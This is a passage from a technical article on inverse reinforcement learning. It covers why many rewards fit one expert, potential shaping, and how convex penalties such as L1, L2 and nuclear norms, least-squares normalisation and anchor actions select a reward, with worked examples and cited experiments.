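# Convex Penalties on the Reward in Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Rewards Linear in Fixed Features

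## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number the agent receives for each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the reward must be inferred. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter operator, inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features, and used the resulting reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades, for instance by inferring what workers value from the job offers they accept.

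Even if we know what an agent would do in every situation, infinitely many reward functions fit its behaviour, and some of them are useless. Picking one requires something beyond the data. A common choice is a convex penalty, a function that assigns a number to every candidate reward. Among rewards that fit equally well, we pick the one with the smallest number. Many researchers instead consider only rewards that are weighted sums of a few chosen features. That restriction is also a penalty, equal to zero for the allowed rewards and infinite for all others.

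### Decision processes and occupancy measures

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a distribution ν over starting states, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Both sets are finite unless stated otherwise. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and the agent wants a policy with a high expected value of the discounted sum r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

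For the inverse problem it helps to describe a policy by where it takes the agent. The occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one. Now take any function h of state and action and ask for its discounted average along the agent's path. Each pair (s,a) contributes h(s,a) times the discounted probability of being there, so the average is the sum of h(s,a)μ(s,a) over all pairs, written h·μ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis on this identity. With h = r it shows that expected reward, scaled by 1 − γ, is r·μ, which is linear in the occupancy measure and also linear in the reward.

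A feature φᵢ(s,a) is a measured property of a state-action pair, such as whether a car is braking. Its average under μ is called a feature expectation, which in this example is the discounted share of time the car spends braking. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ, then by the same identity the expected reward is the sum of the feature expectations with weights w. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected reward for any choice of weights.

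Not every list of non-negative numbers summing to one is an occupancy measure. The time spent in a state has to equal the time that flows into it:

Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)ν(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a')μ(s',a'),

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s',a'). These equations, together with μ ≥ 0, cut out a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Each point of it corresponds to a policy, which one reads off by dividing μ(s,a) by the total for the state s (in states the agent never visits, the choice is arbitrary). Finding an optimal policy therefore amounts to maximising a linear function over a polytope.

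### The inverse problem and its trivial solution

Suppose a researcher knows everything about the decision process except the reward, and also knows an expert's policy π_E and hence its occupancy measure μ_E. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which π_E is optimal. This set always includes constant rewards, because if r(s,a) = c everywhere, then r·μ = c for every occupancy measure μ and all policies are optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who put the problem into its modern form in 2000, called this difficulty degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a solver that only checks feasibility may return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

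More data does not help, since the expert's policy is already known exactly in this setting. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that induce the same expert behaviour. The size of the feasible set depends on how one assumes the expert turns rewards into actions.

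### An expert who is exactly optimal

If the expert maximises expected reward and nothing else, feasibility is a list of linear inequalities, one for each rival occupancy measure μ:

r·(μ_E − μ) ≥ 0.

The rewards that satisfy these inequalities form a cone, because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number keeps every inequality true, and so does adding two feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues narrow this set by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which fixes their scale. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove that the set remains a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

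Linear programming duality turns this long list into something easier to read. The expert is optimal for r exactly when there is a function V of the state such that

r(s,a) ≤ V(s) − γE[V(s')] for every pair, with equality wherever the expert goes.

Here E[V(s')] averages over the state that follows s and a. V(s) serves as the best total reward obtainable from s, and the gap between the two sides is what the agent would lose by taking action a once and behaving optimally afterwards. This loss must be zero for every action the expert takes, but it can be any non-negative amount for actions the expert avoids. The trivial solution is allowed because the loss can be zero for those actions too. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an explicit formula for the condition, with a free non-negative loss for each untaken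 action. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if all these losses are strictly positive, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

The cone of feasible rewards is large even in a tiny problem, because the expert's choice shows which action is best but not by how much. Suppose there is one state, to which the agent always returns, and three actions, and the expert always takes action 1. The feasible rewards are then all triples (r₁, r₂, r₃) with r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃. These include (1, 0, 0), (5, 4.9, −100) and (0, 0, 0).

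### An expert who also values randomness

A different model gives the expert a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The soft-optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus entropy. (Some papers put a weight λ on the entropy; it equals one here.) Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the form of this policy in a few lines. Let V(s) be the best attainable total from state s, bonuses included, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. In state s the agent chooses probabilities q to maximise Σₐ qₐQ(s,a) + H(q). Setting the derivative to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, makes each qₐ proportional to exp Q(s,a). Hence

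π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]. The policy is observable and V is not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V could be anything at all. For any function f of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s')]

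has π as its soft-optimal policy and f as its value function. To check this, put the reward into the definition of Q with V = f. The γ terms cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + f(s), and the log of the summed exponentials is f(s) again because the probabilities sum to one. Discounting ensures that the equation for V has no other solution.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent entries, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The policy therefore leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one per state, which matches the free choice of f's value in each state.

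The simplest choice is f = 0, which makes the log-policy itself a feasible reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) starts from this reward. An expert with this reward would behave the same if it ignored the future entirely, so even a far-sighted expert's behaviour can always be explained as short-sighted.

The feasible set is now much thinner than the cone, and every reward in it leads back to the expert's policy. The constant reward leads to uniformly random behaviour, so it drops out unless the expert acts that way. Scale now affects behaviour too, because doubling a reward makes the soft-optimal agent more decisive. These gains depend on the strong assumption that how often the expert takes an inferior action measures precisely how inferior it is. Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrators rarely fit either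 model perfectly. An expert who never takes some action does not fit the soft model, since the logarithm of zero is not a finite reward.

The same formula can also be derived without assuming that the agent prefers randomness. In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, the agent maximises reward, but each action also carries a private random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), centred at zero and with unit scale, the choice probabilities and the equation for Q are the same as those above. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two models from records of states and actions. The form of the bonus matters more than the choice between these models. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that the clean result depends on entropy and may fail for other bonuses, such as sparse Tsallis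 entropy, which allows the agent to give some actions probability zero. For those actions, the inequalities from the exactly optimal case apply again.

### Potential shaping

If two rewards are both feasible for the same soft-optimal expert, their difference has the form f(s) − γE[f(s')], because the log-policy cancels in the subtraction. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping, which Ng and coauthors introduced in 1999 to give a learning agent hints without changing the optimal policy.

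Shaping works because the added terms cancel along any path. The agent receives f(s₀) − γf(s₁) at the first step, γ(f(s₁) − γf(s₂)) at the second, and so on, which sums to f(s₀) whatever path it takes. Suppose γ = 0.9 and f is 10 at home and 0 on the road. An agent on the road loses 9 by entering the home and gains 10, discounted to 9, by leaving one step later, so the two cancel. Shaping therefore raises r·μ by the same amount for every occupancy measure μ. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes this geometrically, with the shaping directions perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. Adding a constant c to the reward is the special case in which f equals c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

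For a soft-optimal expert, then, shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, except that the reward is also undetermined on state-action pairs the expert reaches with probability zero. Skalse and colleagues, who let the reward depend on the next state as well, find that it can also be raised for one next state and lowered for another, provided the average over next states stays the same. This further ambiguity doesn't arise for rewards of the form r(s,a). An exactly optimal expert also leaves the shaping term undetermined, along with how much worse each untaken action is.

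Shaping also makes the numerical distance between a recovered reward and the true one a poor measure of error. The two rewards can be far apart and produce identical behaviour, while a small error in a critical state can change the behaviour a great deal. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend comparing the values that the learned policy and the expert's policy achieve under the true reward, which is possible only in tests where the true reward is known.

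The term E[f(s')] depends on the transition probabilities, so a change to r(s,a) that is harmless shaping in one environment may change the optimal behaviour in another.

### The three-action expert

Return to the single state with three actions, and let the expert now choose them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Since the state never changes, the occupancy measure is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for any discount factor. The shaping term is f − γf, a single arbitrary number, so the feasible rewards for a soft-optimal expert are

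(log 0.7, log 0.2, log 0.1) + b = (−0.357, −1.609, −2.303) + b

for any constant b. They form a straight line in three-dimensional space. With b = 2.303 the triple becomes (1.946, 0.693, 0). All along the line, action 1 beats action 2 by 1.253 and action 2 beats action 3 by 0.693. Behaviour fixes these gaps and leaves the overall level open. If one doubled the gaps, the soft-optimal probabilities would move to about 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019.

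If the researcher had assumed that this expert was exactly optimal, only the constant rewards would have been feasible, because an agent who maximises reward alone and still uses all three actions must be indifferent between them.

### Convex functions and their conjugates

Using a penalty to choose a point on such a line, or in such a cone, requires some convex analysis. A function ψ is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them: ψ(tr + (1 − t)r') ≤ tψ(r) + (1 − t)ψ(r') for all t between 0 and 1. For example, the function x² is convex. Halfway between 0 and 2 it equals 1, which is less than 2, the average of its values at 0 and 2. A reward regulariser is a convex function of the whole reward, with one input for every state-action pair.

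Many regularisers come from norms. A norm ‖r‖ measures the size of a vector r. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of the sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their norms. The vector (3, −4) has size 5 in the Euclidean norm, 7 in the norm that adds the absolute values of the entries, and 4 in the norm that takes the largest absolute value. All norms are convex.

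An indicator penalty is zero for rewards in an allowed set and infinite outside it. It is convex whenever the set contains the line segment between any two of its members. If every entry of the three-action expert's reward must lie between −1 and 1, only the part of the line with b between about 1.303 and 1.357 remains.

The convex conjugate of ψ is the function

ψ*(x) = sup over r of (x·r − ψ(r)),

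where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no r attains it. For a single number and ψ(r) = r²/2, the best r is x itself and ψ*(x) = x²/2. The derivation of the soft-optimal policy contained another example: maximising Σₐ qₐQ(s,a) + H(q) over probabilities computes the conjugate of negative entropy, which is the log of the summed exponentials.

If x is the difference between two policies' occupancy measures, then x·r is the difference in their expected reward under the reward r, and ψ*(x) is the largest value of x·r minus the penalty on r, over all rewards r. For the three-action expert and an agent that picks uniformly at random, x is about (0.367, −0.133, −0.233). Under the indicator penalty that keeps every entry of r between −1 and 1, the reward that separates the two policies most is (1, −1, −1), and ψ*(x) is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, about 0.733.

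## Choosing one reward among those that fit exactly

When a researcher knows the expert's policy exactly, every feasible reward explains it equally well, and a penalty ψ only breaks the tie:

minimise ψ(r) over all feasible rewards r.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) treats several selection rules as cases of this problem and notes that researchers have not agreed on which to use.

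If ψ is strictly convex, meaning that between any two points its graph lies strictly below the line joining them, at most one feasible reward has the smallest penalty, whereas some other penalties allow several. If two different feasible rewards both had the smallest penalty, the reward halfway between them would also be feasible and have a smaller penalty, a contradiction. The argument works for the cone of an exactly optimal expert and for the shaping family of a soft-optimal one, since both contain the segment between any two of their members.

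### Ng and Russell's linear program

If the expert is exactly optimal, minimising a norm of the reward selects the zero reward, which is feasible and has the smallest norm. Ng and Russell therefore added a second criterion in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, that the value of the expert's action should exceed that of the next-best action by as much as possible.

Their rewards depend only on the state, so a reward is a vector R with one entry per state. Number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1, and let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action. The expert's values are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, which is shorthand for the discounted sum R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + ⋯. In state s, the expert's action leads action a by

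Dₐ(s) = Σ (P(s'|s,1) − P(s'|s,a)) V(s'),

where the sum runs over next states s'. The reward in s itself drops out, since the agent collects it whatever it does. (The lead in total reward is γ times this number, which makes no difference to its sign.) Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the program as

maximise Σₛ minₐ Dₐ(s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

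subject to Dₐ(s) ≥ 0 for every state and every action a other than 1, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

The first sum is the margin, which adds up over states how much the value of the expert's action exceeds that of the next-best action. Shehab and colleagues liken it to opportunity cost in economics. The second sum is the L1 norm of the reward. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it pushes the solution towards rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The L1 penalty grows by λ per unit of reward even when the reward is small, so a state's reward stays at zero unless changing it adds more than λ per unit to the margin.

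The whole program minimizes a convex penalty over the feasible cone. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so the negative of the margin is convex, and the bound R_max acts as an indicator penalty. Unlike a norm, this penalty depends on the expert's policy and the environment as well as the reward.

Doubling R doubles both the margin and the norm, and therefore the objective. If some feasible reward makes the objective positive, scaling that reward up increases the objective until some entry reaches R_max. If no feasible reward does, R = 0 is optimal. The optimum changes at λ₀, the largest ratio of margin to norm among feasible rewards. Skanda Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this threshold and recommends a λ just below λ₀, where the reward is as simple as it can be without being zero.

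The single state with three actions shows the jumps. Let the expert always take action 1, apply the program to rewards on actions, and set the bound to 1. The objective becomes

r₁ − max(r₂, r₃) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|).

Raising r₁ by one unit adds 1 to the margin and λ to the penalty. Lowering r₂ and r₃ together by one unit also adds 1 to the margin, but it adds 2λ to the penalty. So the program returns (1, −1, −1) when λ is below ½, (1, 0, 0) when λ is between ½ and 1, and (0, 0, 0) when λ is above 1. At λ = ½, every reward (1, −t, −t) with t between 0 and 1 is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio describe the margin and the L1 norm as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution, and they do give one here except when λ is ½ or 1.

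This solution is strongly biased because the margin term makes the expert's choices look as clear-cut as the bound and λ allow, whether or not they were. Suppose the true reward is (5, 4.9, −100). The expert values the first two actions almost equally and the third far less, but it always takes action 1, so the program returns the same reward, (1, 0, 0). Ng and Russell called their criteria "natural heuristics".

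### Fixing the margin and minimising the size

Komanduru and Honorio instead require a margin of at least 1 in every state, minimising the L1 norm of R subject to Dₐ(s) ≥ 1. This rules out the zero reward and needs neither λ nor R_max. The value 1 is arbitrary, since scaling the reward scales the margin. The method excludes experts for whom every reward that fits leaves the expert's action tied with another in some state, because scaling cannot make a zero margin positive.

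Besides breaking ties, the L1 norm in this program limits the effect of errors in estimated transition probabilities. Each lead Dₐ(s) is a weighted sum of the entries of R, with weights that come from those probabilities. If each estimated weight is within ε of its true value, the computed lead is wrong by at most ε times the L1 norm of R, so a reward with a smaller norm allows larger errors in the weights. Suppose some reward of norm 1 gives the expert a lead of at least β everywhere. Komanduru and Honorio prove that if ε ≤ β/2, the reward computed from the estimates makes the expert's policy optimal in the true environment.

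They compared the two programs on 30 random environments with five states and five actions, and on 30 more with seven of each. Given enough samples, their program returned a valid reward in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's did so far less often on the same estimates. This is probably because Ng and Russell maximise the sum of the margins, which can leave the margin in some states at zero, where even a tiny estimation error can make it negative.

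The L2 norm gives a quadratic program instead. In the version that Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out, the reward is w·φ(s,a) and the problem is to

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ(s,a)

subject to V(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + γE[V(s')] + 1 − ξ(s,a) and ξ(s,a) ≥ 0

for each action the expert does not take, where V is the value of the expert's policy under w·φ. The slack ξ(s,a) is the amount by which the lead falls short of 1, and C sets the price of falling short. Slacks keep the problem solvable even when no reward in the class gives the expert a full margin.

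For the expert who always takes action 1, with a separate weight for each action, this program returns (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) if C is at least ⅓. For smaller C it returns (2C, −C, −C), which shrinks smoothly to zero as C decreases, whereas the linear program's reward jumps to zero at λ₀. The L1 norm with the same unit margin gives (1, 0, 0). The squared norm is strictly convex, so its solution is always unique, but it spreads the reward over all three actions, while L1 puts it all on one.

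### When the expert is soft-optimal

The penalty doesn't need a margin term when the expert is soft-optimal, because the choice probabilities already determine the differences between the actions' rewards. For the expert with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the feasible rewards are (−0.357, −1.609, −2.303) + b, where b is a constant added to every entry, and a plain norm is enough to choose b. Minimizing the sum of squares makes the entries average zero, and minimizing the sum of absolute values makes the middle entry zero. If the squares are weighted by the expert's choice probabilities, minimizing their sum makes the weighted average zero.

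| What the penalty measures | b | Selected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (L2) | 1.42 | (1.07, −0.19, −0.88) |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 1.61 | (1.25, 0, −0.69) |
| Largest absolute value | 1.33 | (0.97, −0.28, −0.97) |
| Squares weighted by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.80 | (0.45, −0.81, −1.50) |

All four rewards induce the same policy, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would draw different conclusions about the expert from each. Action 2 looks neutral in the second row and clearly undesirable in the fourth. The L1 solution gives action 2 a reward of zero only because action 2 ranks between the other two. With an even number of actions, minimizing the L1 norm may not single out one reward. If an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, every b from 0.223 to 1.609 gives the same L1 norm of 1.386.

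With several states, the free quantity is the whole function f in the formula that Cao and colleagues proved, r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s')]. Under the sum of squares, choosing f is an ordinary least-squares regression with one unknown per state. Setting the derivatives to zero gives, for every state s,

Σₐ r(s,a) = γ Σ P(s|s',a') r(s',a'),

where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs (s',a'). The total reward in a state must match the discounted reward on the pairs that lead into it. Because the transition probabilities appear here, two experts with identical policies in different environments generally get different rewards.

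### The canonical least-squares reward

The plain sum of squares gives the same weight to a state-action pair the expert almost never visits as to one it visits constantly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) weights each pair by ρ(s,a), the long-run share of time the expert spends there. This share is undiscounted, so it generally differs from the occupancy measure. The paper defines the canonical least-squares reward as the feasible reward that minimizes Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a)².

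We can interpret the definition geometrically by treating rewards as vectors, where g and h are perpendicular when Σ ρ(s,a) g(s,a) h(s,a) = 0. The shaping terms f(s) − γE[f(s')] form a subspace, since sums and multiples of shaping terms are also shaping terms. The feasible rewards form a parallel copy of that subspace, shifted to pass through the log-policy. The shortest vector in this copy is the one perpendicular to the subspace, and we find it by subtracting from the log-policy its orthogonal projection onto the subspace.

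For the projection to pick out a single f, different functions f must give different shaping terms. With infinitely many states the subspace must also be closed, or there may be no shortest vector. One inequality settles both. Let ‖·‖ be the length under the weights ρ. Averaging f over the next state cannot make it longer, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the present one. So γE[f(s')] has length at most γ‖f‖, and

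‖f − γE[f(s')]‖ ≥ (1 − γ)‖f‖.

A non-zero f therefore always produces a non-zero shaping term. Weighting by the discounted occupancy measure would also work, with 1 − √γ in place of 1 − γ, because the flow equations bound how often a state occurs as the next state relative to how often it occurs as the current state.

Setting f to a constant in the perpendicularity condition shows that the canonical reward averages zero along the expert's long-run path. In the three-action example, 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 1.50 is zero up to rounding. Because this average is zero by construction, the sign of an entry does not show whether the expert likes or dislikes an outcome in any absolute sense.

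In practice, the researcher fits a policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, takes its logarithm and projects the result. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in the log-policy. Belomestny and colleagues use this bound to obtain rates of convergence. They present the projected reward as one agreed representative of the feasible rewards and do not claim that the projection removes the underlying ambiguity.

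### Anchor actions

Economists more often fix part of the reward in advance. They choose an action such as doing nothing and set its reward to zero in every state, as John Rust did in a 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this device in a method called GenPQR. The researcher picks a reference distribution m(a|s) over actions and a function g(s), and requires that

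Σₐ m(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every state s.

An anchor action is the case where m puts all its weight on one action. The rewards that satisfy these equations form an affine set, a flat set that need not contain the origin, so the requirement is an indicator penalty. It gives one equation per state, exactly as many as the numbers the expert's policy leaves undetermined.

To see that only one reward survives, take an anchor action a₀ with known reward g(s) and substitute the formula for feasible rewards:

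f(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[f(s')], where s' follows s and a₀.

This is the ordinary equation for the value of a policy that always takes a₀ and collects g(s) − log π(a₀|s) at each step. When γ is below 1, it has exactly one bounded solution. The computation therefore requires only training a classifier to predict the expert's action and then estimating a value function with standard regressions.

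Three of the rewards in the table above are also normalisations of this kind. Anchoring action 2 at zero gives the L1 reward, a uniform m with g = 0 gives the L2 reward, and setting m equal to the expert's policy gives the canonical reward. This agreement depends on having only one state. With several states, the least-squares conditions relate each state's total to its neighbours', while an affine normalisation holds in each state separately.

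Shaping shifts every policy's value equally, so two policies differ in value by the same amount under every feasible reward. A researcher who only wants to rank policies can therefore use the log-policy as the reward and skip the normalisation, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed.

When the reward itself matters, the anchor should be an action the expert takes often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR in simulations with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its value function only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and the anchor making up 16% of actions, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and the anchor making up 25% of actions, GenPQR's error was 0.60 and DeepPQR's was 0.70. When the number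 of actions grew to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor's true reward was zero in all these simulations, so they measure how well each method estimates a reward when the normalisation is correct, and an incorrect normalisation would bias both methods.

### Few switches and few features

Shehab and colleagues choose by structure. In their setting the task lasts a fixed number of steps T and the reward can change over time, as when an animal explores, gets thirsty and later heads home. The feasible rewards are

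rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + fₜ(s) − γE[fₜ₊₁(s')], with f_T = 0.

Each step now has its own free function of the state, so a reward drawn from this set will typically change at every step. One of the two selection rules picks the reward that changes least often.

The number of changes in the reward is not a convex penalty. Even the function that equals 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else is not convex, because its value at 1 is 1, which is more than ½, the average of its values at 0 and 2. Minimising such counts is hard in general, but a greedy algorithm solves this problem exactly. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards, using bisection to find the longest final stretch of time that a single constant reward can explain. It then repeats the search from the beginning of that stretch. Each test of a stretch checks whether a system of linear equations has a solution.

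Potential shaping prevents the greedy method's early choices from spoiling later ones. Suppose a reward that is constant over time explains a stretch when the values at its end are f, but the part already solved requires f + δ. Adding δ(s) − γE[δ(s')] to the reward at every step of the stretch corrects the mismatch and keeps the reward constant. The published proof changes the reward only at the last step, which would make it no longer constant, and adding the term at every step fixes this error. If a constant reward can explain a stretch, one can also explain any part of it, so no other solution can cover more steps than the greedy one with the same number of switches, and none uses fewer switches overall.

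The other rule is to choose rewards that can be built from as few features as possible, when the features are unknown. Let the rewards r₀, …, r_{T−1} be the columns of a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number of features needed to write every rₜ as a weighted sum of them, so the rule is to minimise the rank. If the reward never changes, the rank is at most one, so the rule does not help choose between rewards. Rank is not convex either. It is the number of non-zero singular values of the matrix, which measure how far the matrix stretches space in different directions. Shehab and colleagues replace it with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, just as the L1 norm replaces the number of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values. The nuclear norm is convex, but its minimiser need not have the lowest rank.

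The experiments tested both rules in a 5 × 5 gridworld with five actions (four moves and staying put), some random wind, a home cell in the top left and a water cell at the bottom. Each run lasted 50 steps. The switching experiment used ten random rewards, each with five switches, and scored the recovered switch times with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing. When the policies were estimated, the feasible set was widened to allow for sampling error.

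| Trajectories | Agreement with true switch times | Switches found (true number 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 800,000 | 0.674 | 3.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

With the exact policy, the method makes no errors. Otherwise it needs a huge amount of data, since eight million trajectories amount to 320,000 observations for each combination of cell and time step. With less data, the widened set includes simpler rewards, so the algorithm finds fewer switches than there are.

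In the feature experiment, the true reward was a weighted sum of two features, being at home and being at the water, with weights that drifted at random. The nuclear norm recovered both features closely once Shehab and colleagues had rotated the recovered features to line up with the true ones. Any method of this kind needs that rotation because many sets of features span the same rewards. They then re-optimised the reward learned from the exact policy in two altered gridworlds, one with walls and one with sticky cells that hold the agent in place with probability 0.8. The scores are log-likelihoods of behaviour that is optimal for the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

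| Policy | With walls | With sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Optimal for the nuclear-norm reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Expert's original policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Earlier method for time-varying rewards | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy method, constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The nuclear-norm reward closed about 94% of the gap between the unchanged policy and the best possible one in the world with walls, and about 73% in the sticky one. With walls, both earlier methods did worse than the unchanged policy. These results are limited evidence about tie-breaking, because neither earlier method chooses among the rewards that fit exactly, as least squares on the same feasible set would. The constant-reward method also cannot represent a drifting reward, even when given the true features. Since the true reward was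 designed to have rank two, the experiment shows that a correct structural assumption helps a reward carry over, but it does not test how much harm a wrong one does.

### What could justify the choice

Researchers usually defend these penalties by appealing to simplicity. Shehab and colleagues cite Occam's razor, and Ng and Russell's L1 term rests on the idea that small rewards are simple. But the penalties define simplicity differently. The L1 norm favours rewards with many zeros in whatever coordinates the researcher uses, and the nuclear norm favours rewards with few features, so the two can select different rewards. Simple rewards are also not always the most useful. Vaidyanath notes that Ng and Russell hoped to go on to find rewards that are easy to learn from. A reward that is zero everywhere except at the goal is very simple, but a learning agent may wander for a long time before it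 receives any reward.

Interpretability is a more modest aim. A reward with five switches is easier to inspect than one that changes at all 50 steps, so a person may spot an error in it. This is a reason to report the simpler reward, but not to think that the expert has it, unless one already expects such experts to have simple rewards.

Choosing a reward by convention requires no assumption about the expert, and is harmless if we use only what all feasible rewards share, such as the differences in value between policies. It causes trouble when someone forgets that the choice was a convention. For example, in the three-action problem with γ = 0.9, we can add an option that gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. At each step, a soft-optimal agent takes this option about 0.2% of the time under the L1 reward, 1.3% under the L2 reward, and 28% under the canonical least-squares reward. All three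 rewards fit the expert's original behaviour perfectly and differ only by a constant, but in the new environment that constant changes the value of continuing.

One can also choose the reward with the best worst-case performance in the intended use, but this requires knowing that use in advance. The remaining option is to use additional evidence, such as data on outcomes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives the example of medical decisions, where historical records may show how patients in a given condition fared under standard care. These outcomes provide an estimate of the average reward in each state, which can be used as g(s). In a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 additional trajectories of outcomes, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.210 with this normalisation, compared with 0.443 with a correct anchor action and no outcome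 data.

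## How a penalty on the reward becomes a tolerance for imitation error

A researcher who knows the expert's policy exactly can require a perfect fit and use the penalty only to choose among the rewards that fit. But demonstrations are a finite sample, and a reward that reproduces the sample perfectly also reproduces its chance features. If a driver happened never to brake on some stretch of road, a perfect fit requires a learner that never brakes there. It can then be worth accepting a slightly worse fit in exchange for a smaller penalty. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed how this trade-off affects the learner's policy. The penalty on the reward becomes a penalty on the differences between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's, given by the convex conjugate ψ*.

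### The penalised objective

Ho and Ermon write the problem in costs. In rewards, it is to

minimise ψ(r) + J(r) − r·μ_E over all rewards r,

where J(r) is the soft-optimal value, the most that any policy can collect in reward and entropy together:

J(r) = max over μ of [r·μ + H̄(μ)].

Here μ ranges over the polytope of occupancy measures. With μ(s) = Σₐ μ(s,a), the term H̄(μ) = −Σ μ(s,a) log(μ(s,a)/μ(s)) is the entropy of the policy, averaged over the states it visits. Both J and H̄ carry the same factor 1 − γ as r·μ. (Ho and Ermon leave this factor out, so their ψ corresponds to (1 − γ)ψ here.)

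The difference J(r) − r·μ_E measures how badly r explains the expert. To see why, take the formula r(s,a) = log π_r(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')], where π_r is the soft-optimal policy for r and V is its value function, and average both sides over μ_E. The value terms cancel along the expert's path except at the start, where they leave J(r). Hence

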